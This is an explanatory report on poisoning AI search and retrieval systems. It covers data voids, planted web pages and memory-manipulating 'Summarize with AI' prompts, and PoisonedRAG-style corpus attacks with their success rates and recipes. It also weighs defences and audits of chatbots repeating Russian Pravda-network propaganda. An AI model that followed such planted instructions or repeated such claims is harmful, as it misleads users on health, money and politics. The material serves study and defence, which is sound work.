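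The score measures whether a passage is about the question, not whether it is true. If the system reads five passages and only two genuine ones exist on the topic, at least three of the five must be planted or irrelevant, so someone who publishes three pages can outnumber the genuine ones. On a topic with thousands of good pages, the system may never read an ordinary planted page.

Google (2024) gave a similar explanation for some strange answers in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Hardly anyone had ever searched for "How many rocks should I eat?", and few pages discussed the question seriously.

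### An invented hot dog champion

In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily one person could fill such a gap. He published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website and ranked himself first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that doesn't exist. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to take part.

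Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, although Gizmodo notes it may have been slower to find the page. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

When Gizmodo tried later, Google no longer named Germain, and ChatGPT called the claim fake when pressed. ChatGPT linked to his page and to several follow-ups about the experiment, so the correction may have come partly from new pages that filled the data void. But coverage can also strengthen a false claim. A Business Insider reporter published a rival ranking with herself in first place, and the assistant she tried still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim, even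 though the BBC article said it was untrue.

Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. His interviewer at Scientific American searched for it during their conversation, and the AI Overview described two of the fictional officers as real. These few searches were on subjects that nobody else had written about, so they can't show how often assistants repeat planted claims in general.

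### Companies that recommend themselves

Businesses use the same method on questions that people do ask. In one example from Germain's investigation, listed by Gizmodo, an AI answer falsely called a brand of cannabis gummies "free from side effects". Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts came straight from press releases. PPC Land reports that by May 2025 search specialists had noticed AI Overviews citing companies' rankings of themselves. Germain mentions an unnamed study in which ChatGPT cited such a ranking in about 44% of searches for the best product of some kind.

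In May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" to its definition of search spam. Pages that break the spam policies can lose their place in search results. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google considers the change a clarification of rules it already enforced.

Some companies try to influence the assistant's memory instead of its search results. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies, mostly behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. The button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, including a security firm, and several gave health or financial advice. Free tools for adding the buttons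 are available online.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot. Its defences include filtering known prompts, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and letting users view and delete saved memories. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust comments that strangers post there.

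### Five texts among 21 million

Documents inside an organisation are harder for outsiders to reach, but an insider can add to them, and some organisations fill their databases from Wikipedia or the web. Zou and colleagues studied how many false texts an attacker would need. For each of 100 questions per dataset, they chose a false answer and added five short texts to the database to support it. The simulated attacker could not see the database, the encoder or the language model.

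| Source of the passages | Passages | Share planted per question | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Natural Questions) | 2.7 million | 0.00019% | 97% |
| Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 5.2 million | 0.00010% | 99% |
| Web pages (MS-MARCO) | 8.8 million | 0.00006% | 91% |
| English Wikipedia, 2018 | 21.0 million | 0.00002% | 94% to 100% |

These results are for Google's PaLM 2. On the first three databases, the attack worked on at least 88% of questions with each of the eight models tested. Its success rate changed little when the database was eight times as large, because the planted texts only have to rank among the five that the assistant retrieves. A false row in a prediction table can likewise outweigh hundreds of genuine ones when it matches the case being predicted.

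Each planted text had to match the question closely enough to rank among the top five results and lead the model to the false answer. On Natural Questions, texts that only repeated the question always reached the top five but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Texts with only the false claim worked on 69% of questions, since many did not reach the top five. Texts that combined the question and the false claim worked on 97%.

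The test favoured the attacker, who planted five texts per question when the system read only five passages, so the model often received no genuine passage. The attack became weaker when the system read more than five, because the additional passages were genuine. But simple defences did little in *PoisonedRAG*. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced false answers on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%, and removing exact duplicates had no effect. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) then restricted the attacker to one planted text per question and still reported that its attack worked better than earlier ones.

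### Agreement between passages

One defence, used by RobustRAG, is to have the model answer from each passage separately and accept the most common answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for passages that are consistent with each other and can give more weight to sources with a higher rank or reliability score.

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested both defences against three planted passages competing for five places among the passages given to the model. Without a defence, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the attacker's answer to 57.6% of the questions for which it received at least one planted passage. Each defence reduced this only to 51.2%. When there was no attack, each defence also reduced correct answers from 32.8% to 21.6%. The two defences chose the same answers throughout this short-answer test, so it may be a poor measure of the benefit of reliability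 scores.

Voting worked reasonably well when only one planted passage got through, giving false answers to 22.8% of questions. That rose to 51.9% with two planted passages and 59.1% with three. Two planted passages out of five can win the vote because the genuine passages don't all contain the correct answer. If only one of the other three does, the false answer wins by two votes to one.

Some of these methods have mathematical guarantees, which hold only while the number of planted passages stays below a limit. *PRA-RAG* (2026) forms many small groups from the retrieved passages, converts each group into a point and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the points. For example, ten passages can form 120 different groups of three. If one passage is planted, 84 of these groups are clean. If two are planted, only 56 are clean, so any region with more than half of the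 points must include some groups with planted text.

Li and colleagues' main test added the planted passages directly to a list of 50 candidates. When the passages had to reach that list through an ordinary search, at least one got to the model for 76.6% of questions, down from 94.1%, and all three did for 19.9%, down from 52.9%. The attacker's answer would then appear for roughly 40% of all questions instead of 55%.

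### Copies that pose as independent sources

Voting treats each passage as a separate witness, but one person can write them all, and a state propaganda network can publish the same claim on many sites. Software can look for copies by comparing their words:

overlap = words found in both passages / different words found in either

"The bridge opened in 1932" and "Traffic first crossed the bridge in 1932" contain eight different words between them and share four, an overlap of 0.5. A filter that removes passages with an overlap of 0.6 or more would keep both, although they make the same claim.

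Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested such a filter on groups of six planted passages. It caught every group of near-identical copies but none of the reworded groups. A filter that compared meanings instead of words caught 85.8% of the reworded groups at one setting and wrongly flagged 1.8% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. A stricter setting caught 98.6% but flagged 12.1% of honest pairs. Ten honest passages on one topic form 45 pairs, so even the 1.8% rate would often produce a false alarm.

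Rewording also made the false claim more persuasive to the model. Lee and Kim gave a 72-billion-parameter model ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six passages were planted, two supported the correct answer and two were other search results.

| Model's response | Near-identical copies | Reworded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
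| Another answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Reworded copies are almost six times as effective as near-identical ones at producing a particular false answer, but the two work about equally well at making the system useless. A defence that only stops the attacker's answer may therefore leave the user with no answer or a different wrong one. With ordinary search results and no planted passages, the same model answered 44% to 47% of a larger set of questions correctly. The strict scoring exaggerates the errors somewhat, because it counts a correct answer in unexpected wording as wrong.

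Repetition can also override a model's preference for more credible sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people and things, attributed to invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Repeating a less credible source's statement could reverse this preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference for credible sources.

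### Agreement as a warning sign

Li and colleagues' own defence, CoordGuard, treats close agreement as suspicious. For each pair of retrieved passages, it calculates

link = similarity of the two passages × the lower of their two relevance scores

Two passages with a similarity of 0.9 and relevance scores of 0.8 have a link of 0.72. If one had a relevance of only 0.3, the link would be 0.27. CoordGuard groups passages whose links are unusually strong for that question and removes the group with the highest overall score. It can do this for every question or only when that score is higher than usual for honest passages.

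Li and colleagues compared it with other defences on the same questions. TrustRAG clusters passages to find planted ones, and BiRD checks whether rankings are consistent in both directions between the question and the passages. The middle column counts only questions for which a planted passage reached the model.

| Defence | Attacker's answer | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
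| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| BiRD | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| CoordGuard, every question | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, high scores only | 33.1% | 31.5% |

No row is best in both columns. When CoordGuard is used on every question, it prevents most false answers but loses about two fifths of the correct ones, because genuine pages about the same event also resemble each other. It removed passages for 90% of questions that nobody had attacked. The loss of correct answers depends on the material. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, false answers fell from 73.5% to 30.9%, while correct answers without an attack fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The check adds about 33 milliseconds per question, less than a tenth of the time the model takes to write its answer.

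Planted passages that gave different reasons for the same false claim misled the undefended model more often (67.8% of cases rather than 55.8%), but did not get past CoordGuard more often. A single planted passage is harder to catch because there is no second one to link it to. In a controlled comparison, the defended model gave the false answer 21.3% of the time with one planted passage and 6.7% with two. An attack with one text per question, like the one from 2025, may therefore test this defence better. Li and colleagues also did not test an attacker who optimised against the whole system, or models with more than 9 billion parameters.

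### Approved sources and visible links

*RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a defence which examines only the text relies on material the attacker controls. A list of approved sources depends instead on where a document comes from. Such a list would have excluded Germain's personal website, and an organisation can apply one easily by limiting who may add documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a less strict version called RAGRank, which includes a source's authority in the search score.

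The experiments by Schuster and colleagues are only indirect evidence for source lists, because they measured preferences between labels rather than protection against planted pages. A list also excludes true information that only small sites publish. An approved site may still carry text from strangers, as Wikipedia and newspaper comment sections do. An attacker can also write a label such as "government agency" if the label comes from the page itself.

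Showing the source of each claim lets users judge it for themselves. A reader who sees that a ranking of hot dog eaters comes from the winner's own website has good reason to doubt it. But Germain tells Scientific American that few people click on the links, and that the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the claim. He recommends checking the original source for anything that concerns health or money. Source links also help an organisation after an error, because staff can use them to find the planted document and delete it.

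## The Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

One reporter got chatbots to repeat a false claim that he was a champion hot dog eater by publishing a single web page. The Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda sites, publishes millions of articles a year, many about the war in Ukraine. Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about how much of this material chatbots repeat. Their estimates for Russian propaganda in general range from 5% to 71% of answers, mostly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things.

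### Millions of copied articles

"Pravda" is Russian for "truth". According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, the French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and called it "Portal Kombat". Its operators write little themselves. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes about 150 seemingly independent sites that republish material from Russian state media, government agencies and pro-Kremlin influencers.

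Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, citing the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. The Finnish company CheckFirst later found a way to read the network's data directly. *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, uses this data and counts over 3.7 million articles taken from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. The sites translate the same items into dozens of languages, so they contain far fewer separate claims than articles.

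Wikipedia also links to some of these pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four fifths of the links were on pages in Russian and Ukrainian. Such a link may lead a search engine to rate a Pravda page as more credible, although an editor may have cited the page to show what Russian propaganda claims.

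### Evidence on the network's purpose

LLM grooming is the mass publication of claims online to get language models to learn or retrieve them. The term refers to the intent, so a campaign can count as grooming even if no chatbot repeats its claims.

*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (American Sunlight Project, 2025) examined 108 new domains and subdomains and concluded that the network "appears" to be set up to flood language models. It based this on the sites' design, which was so unpleasant to use that software seemed a more likely audience than people. The sites also publish sitemaps, which are lists of pages that help crawlers find them. But any site that wants search traffic publishes sitemaps, and the sites may be unpleasant to use only because a program assembled their pages badly in dozens of languages.

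The network may also be meant to evade sanctions. The EU has banned several Russian state media outlets, and according to DFRLab the network gets around such bans by republishing their content at other addresses. Chatbots would then pick up the copies even if the operators meant them only for human readers.

Some Russian propagandists do want to influence AI. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who works as a propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from 73 leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions. According to one plan, a project aimed at Germany had already created 200,000 web pages. Its monthly targets included editing 100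 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. Another plan proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, with pro-Russian passages in the most-read pages.

Most of the files don't carry the firm's logo, but European officials and researchers consider them genuine. Bloomberg used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. Its reporters, Baker and Bengani, also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, which the hosting provider suspended in June 2026. The files are good evidence that a Russian contractor planned to influence chatbots. But Baker and Bengani report no measured effect on any chatbot and don't connect the firm to Pravda.

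### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in the Common Crawl archive. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl of two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it.

A small share can still matter for a claim that few other pages discuss. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but that experiment used a made-up keyword with no competing text, whereas a claim about Ukraine has to compete with a great deal of other text.

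To test whether a model had learned any propaganda, the researchers used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. A base model has not yet been trained to act as a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. They gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

The model reproduced one article almost word for word, a January 2023 piece from the Russian state outlet RT that repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. The same method failed with "Reliable Russian News", a site run by a long-standing Russian operation called Doppelgänger. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages in 2023, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of their text.

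The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the model couldn't be used for a proper test of Pravda itself. DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised", but its results don't show that any model has learned from Pravda.

Before an archived page can affect an answer, the developer still has to use that crawl, and the page has to survive the removal of duplicates and the quality filters, which Meta and other developers apply before training. The model then has to learn something from the page. A model usually memorizes exact wording only if the text appears many times in its training data. Even a model that can reproduce an article when given its first sentence may reject the article's claim when a user asks about it, especially after further training as a chatbot.

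A failed test is hard to interpret too. DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as a sign that archived pages don't always reach a model, but Llama may have been trained on each of those pages once and absorbed some of their claims without the wording. The RT result doesn't show that the model learned the article from RT's own site, since other websites may have reprinted it.

DFRLab recommends that developers search archives for known propaganda before they train on them, because removing it later is much harder.

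### Six audits of chatbot answers

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, started the public argument in March 2025 with *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the test used 15 false stories. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%.

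Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test in April 2025 and found that only 5% of answers supported the false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. They also accuse NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's figures have a separate category for debunking, so this complaint probably concerns borderline answers.

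Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 prompts from NewsGuard's test, wrote five to match very specific Pravda stories, and based the other three on claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. They found 21 answers that supported a false claim. Even if all 21 had come from the NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those 160 answers would be only 13%, so the choice of topics can't explain the whole gap between 5% and 33%. The rest must come from the choice of chatbots, the wording of the questions, the time between the tests or the way the researchers classified the answers.

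Later audits covered sources beyond Pravda. In *Talking points*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and counted citations of any Russian state source. The British think tank Demos tested 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. One of these claims, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026) in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Miller (2026), who led the Demos study, reports 3,000 answers in *AI Manipulation*.

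For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news hardly covers. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies instead asked about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. They work for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research centre that NATO accredits but does not command.

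| Audit | Date | Systems | Questions and sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez (NewsGuard) | March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false stories from Pravda | False story repeated | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok | 13 prompts on Russian disinformation, 416 answers | False claim supported | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 15 questions in 5 languages, 300 answers | Russian state source cited | 18% |
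| Miller (Demos) | July 2026 | 5 models | 50 claims in 3 languages, 3,000 answers | Claim endorsed or treated as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
| GDI | October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Topics with little mainstream coverage, 128 answers each | Contested or false claim repeated | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues (NATO centre) | November 2026 | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | Election questions, 18,263 answers | Source owned or influenced by a hostile state cited | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

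Demos tested models that many chatbot users would never have used. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model in the study had been available only to developers and had since been retired. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model Demos tested from its own finished assistant. Even so, 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

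### Citing, repeating and endorsing

A chatbot can cite a Russian site in order to reject its claim. It can also repeat a claim with a warning, or present it as true without naming any source. GDI's results make it possible to separate some of these cases. Mistral repeated the claim in 71% of its answers and presented it as true in 48% of those:

0.71 × 0.48 = 0.34, or 34% of all its answers

For Claude the same calculation is 0.70 × 0.28, or about 20%. GDI also reports that after repeating a claim, Claude questioned or contradicted it 60% of the time and Mistral 20%. The full set of answers then divides approximately as follows.

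| Treatment of the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Not repeated | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated, then questioned or contradicted | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented as true | 20% | 34% |

Claude and Mistral look equally bad if every repetition of a claim counts as a failure. If only repetitions without a warning count, the rates are 28% for Claude and 57% for Mistral. These rates apply only to topics that GDI chose because reliable coverage was missing, so a typical user would see far fewer such answers. Mistral's 34% and NewsGuard's 33% are close only by coincidence, because the systems and questions were different.

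Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers that cited a Pravda site and 21 that supported a false claim, but only four that did both. The other 17 answers that supported a false claim had no Pravda link for a user or researcher to notice. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. About a third presented the claim as one of several "conflicting reports".

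Because of this difference, the same chatbot can do well in one test and badly in another. Gemini cited the fewest Russian state sources in the test by Maristany de las Casas. It also did best of the five chatbots in a small Latvian experiment, Re:Baltica's *Which AI chatbots rely on Kremlin propaganda sources?* (2025), where the other four all cited Russian-funded or pro-Kremlin sites. But in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, the highest rate of the four chatbots, which works out to 14 of the 21 false answers. Nearly all the Pravda links in that audit came from Copilot.

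Citation counts also depend on which sources researchers classify as propaganda. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about global conflicts. The figure is based on who published the sources, so it can't show how many answers were wrong. In the Latvian election study, the answers were generally factual even though more than a third of those in Russian cited a hostile source. The assistants rarely told users that these sources were tied to a state, which is a problem even when the cited fact is correct.

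Counting links can also miss sources. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out where the claims came from.

The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite Russian state sources. Maristany de las Casas wrote a neutral, a biased and a "malicious" version of each question. The neutral version about refugees asked how European states support them, while the malicious one requested sources on refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. His overall figure of 18% would have been lower if he had asked only neutral questions.

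### The same question, different answers

To measure how often a chatbot contradicts itself, Alyukov and colleagues ran four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and gave each copy the same 13 prompts. They labelled every answer as supporting the false claim or not, then compared the copies using a measure called Hamming loss:

Hamming loss = prompts on which the two runs have different labels / all prompts

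The Hamming loss is the share of prompts on which the labels of two runs differ. If two runs of 13 answers differ on two prompts, the loss is 2/13, or about 0.15. On average, runs of Gemini differed on 17% of prompts, while runs of ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok differed on 3% to 4%.

Gemini's figure suggests that its false answers were largely a matter of chance. Suppose that every answer had the same 13.5% probability of supporting the claim, whatever the prompt. Two runs would then differ whenever one of them supported the claim and the other did not:

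2 × 0.135 × 0.865 = 0.23, or 23% of prompts

If Gemini had instead supported the same few claims every time and never supported the others, the loss would have been zero. The measured 17% is much closer to the first case.

A chatbot that supports every false claim every time has a Hamming loss of zero, so a low score does not show that a chatbot is accurate. The measure also ignores differences between answers with the same label. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state-aligned sites falsely reported as captured. In some answers Mistral found no evidence of a capture, while in others it repeated the Russian claim with a warning, attributed it to the Russian Ministry of Defence without comment, or stated it as fact. A label that records only whether an answer supports the claim would have hidden some of these differences.

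Earlier chatbots may have been less stable. Alyukov and colleagues mention a 2024 study by some of the same researchers in which up to 53% of a chatbot's answers about Russian disinformation differed between runs. Better models or the choice of questions could explain the improvement.

### Russian, English and Latvian

The language of the question made little difference in one audit and a large difference in another. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state sources in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. He did not test Russian, the language in which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found by far the highest rate.

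In their study, assistants cited hostile sources in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. Results were similar for questions about the 2026 Swedish election, where 20.9% of answers in Russian cited hostile sources. A question in Russian tends to retrieve Russian-language pages, and Russian state media publish many of them. The researchers think that Latvia's own Russian-language media, which Moscow has long tried to influence, made the effect stronger there.

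Hostile sources appeared less than half as often in Latvian answers as in English ones. This is surprising, because Latvian has far fewer speakers and small languages should have more data voids. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that AI companies may also employ too few people who know smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out. A shortage of pages does little harm if propagandists haven't written many either, so the mix of publishers in a language may matter more than how many people speak it.

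The result also shows why an audit in English can't certify a chatbot for a whole country. Latvian voters who asked about the same election saw hostile sources almost nine times as often when they asked in Russian.

### Grooming, data voids and ordinary source selection

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, and find little evidence of successful grooming. All 34 Pravda citations came from narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts the researchers wrote to match particular Pravda stories. Questions about the three widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if the network had groomed the models, the citations would have appeared across all types of question.

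This argument is stronger against the claim that Pravda has changed what models learn in training than against the claim that it plants pages for chatbots to find through search. Even a well-planned campaign would succeed mainly in a data void, where few other pages compete. The data void explains why the assistant finds the page, and grooming may explain why someone published it, so the two explanations can both be true.

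An invented event also creates its own data void, as happened with the village of Volnoye. Honest reporters have no reason to write about a capture that never happened, so nearly every page on the subject repeats the claim. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the topic. But Pravda publishes nearly 10,000 articles a day, so some will fall into data voids even if nobody intends it.

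The Cipher Brief opinion article *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* argues that the Social Design Agency's leaked plans make deliberate targeting more likely than it seemed in 2025. It also describes a Chinese state television investigation in which researchers used a commercial tool to flood the web with fake reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker, and chatbots recommended it within hours. The investigation confirms that someone can fill a data void on purpose, but it doesn't show that Russian operators have done so on a large scale.

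The Latvian results fit neither explanation well. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the others led to openly Russian state media and institutions. Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a data void can't be the reason. They also didn't become more common as the election approached, as they might have if a campaign had been trying to influence it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute the citations mainly to the way assistants choose sources. Maristany de las Casas also found only two Pravda links in 300 answers, but he adds that outsiders have too little data to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

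Pravda's small part in these two audits is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has taken over chatbots. Its pages may still matter on obscure topics, where Alyukov and colleagues found them, and the claims it copies may reach chatbots through other sites. The chatbots may also have made up some of the false answers. Alyukov and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the main cause, because they saw no invented web addresses and several chatbots erred on the same prompts.

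If the only problem is that assistants choose poor sources, blocking those sources should help. GDI tested this on Claude with an exclusion list of 191 sites. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers drew on search results that included those sites. With it, only one did. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, with 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

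Copies on other sites may explain the result. When Maristany de las Casas asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited an English RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. In the Demos study, material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice reached the models through 437 links. Miller describes this as one source made to look like many. An exclusion list has to include both the original and its copies, and the operators can register new addresses more easily than researchers can identify them.

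Miller also reports that 98% of the organisation's pages let AI crawlers copy all their text, which he considers a sign that its operators designed the pages for machines. This is weak evidence on its own, because crawlers can also copy a site that sets no rules for them.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill data voids with reliable pages before propaganda does. They also propose warning the chatbot when a search finds few good sources. Neither measure would help much with the well-documented topics in the Latvian study, where the assistants could have found better pages. For those topics, developers would have to change how the assistants rank sources, or at least label state-owned ones.

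### An estimate of 500,000 answers a month

Audits test chatbots on questions that researchers choose, so they don't measure how many people see propaganda. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate that for the EU. For each country, it multiplies the population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, the share of Google searches about Ukraine, and the average number of questions per chatbot visit. This gives a number of answers, 18% of which it counts as "Russian-influenced" because chatbots cited Russian state sources at that rate in the audit by Maristany de las Casas. The result is 504,060 such answers a month.

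The researchers call this a conservative minimum, mainly because they assume that each person who uses a chatbot for news visits it only once a month. Other assumptions push the estimate up. For example, the 18% comes from a test in which two thirds of the questions were biased or malicious, but real users may ask mostly neutral ones. With the 11% rate for neutral questions, the estimate falls to about 308,000.

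The phrase "Russian-influenced" is also broad, since it applies to any answer that cites a Russian state source, including one that quotes a ministry to report the Russian position. At most two of the 300 answers in the audit linked to Pravda. At that rate, about 19,000 answers a month across the EU would include a Pravda link, although a rate based on two links is very uncertain. The American Sunlight Project presents its estimate as evidence of the scale of "groomed outputs", but the calculation doesn't show that grooming caused any of the citations.

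### Attempts by other states

*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes chatbots repeating falsehoods spread by China and Iran as well as Russia. Detector Media's *LLM grooming*, citing the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, reports that both government institutions and disinformation networks are increasingly trying to influence chatbots. But the appearance of state propaganda in a chatbot's answer doesn't prove that anyone wrote it for the chatbot, because the state may have published it for human readers.

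The best-documented Chinese case has the same uncertainty. Glassbridge is Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media content through other websites. DFRLab found many of these sites in Common Crawl, but the pages it checked contained no articles. The sites load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run it when saving a page.

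Paid press releases on the same sites load without JavaScript, and some did reach a model. Llama 3.1 reproduced, almost word for word, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. It also completed phone numbers and web addresses from commercial announcements by firms linked to the network. The firms probably didn't publish their phone numbers to groom a language model, so a model can memorize text that nobody planted for it.

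## Government guidance and law on protecting data

Developers mostly decide for themselves how to keep false data out of their systems, but governments have begun to set expectations through voluntary guidance in the United States and binding law in the European Union. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published guidance on AI data with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance.

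The guidance covers three areas of risk: data obtained from others (the supply chain), data that someone has maliciously altered, and data drift, in which the inputs to a working system stop resembling its training data. It lists ten general practices. Some, such as encryption and secure deletion, mainly protect secrets, and encrypting a false record does not correct it.

### Records of origin, signatures and access

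A provenance record shows where each item of data came from and what has happened to it since. The NSA recommends keeping these records in a database that staff can add to but not overwrite. If an employee corrects an income figure or crops a picture, the database keeps the old version and stores the new one as a separate entry. If a bank learns that a supplier sold it false data, it can use the provenance records to find all of that data and every model trained on it.

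The record begins when the data arrives, so it can't show whether the supplier's figures were true. For a scraped web page, it may contain little more than an address and a date. Copying between sites makes the record even less reliable, because a claim collected from 400 addresses appears to have 400 origins.

A digital signature shows who supplied a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The supplier's software calculates a hash, a code derived from the file's contents, and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if the file has changed or someone signed it with a different key. Under the NSA's scheme, the supplier signs the original data and each employee signs their own changes. If the database fails its check when a training run begins, the developer should stop the run and look for the alteration.

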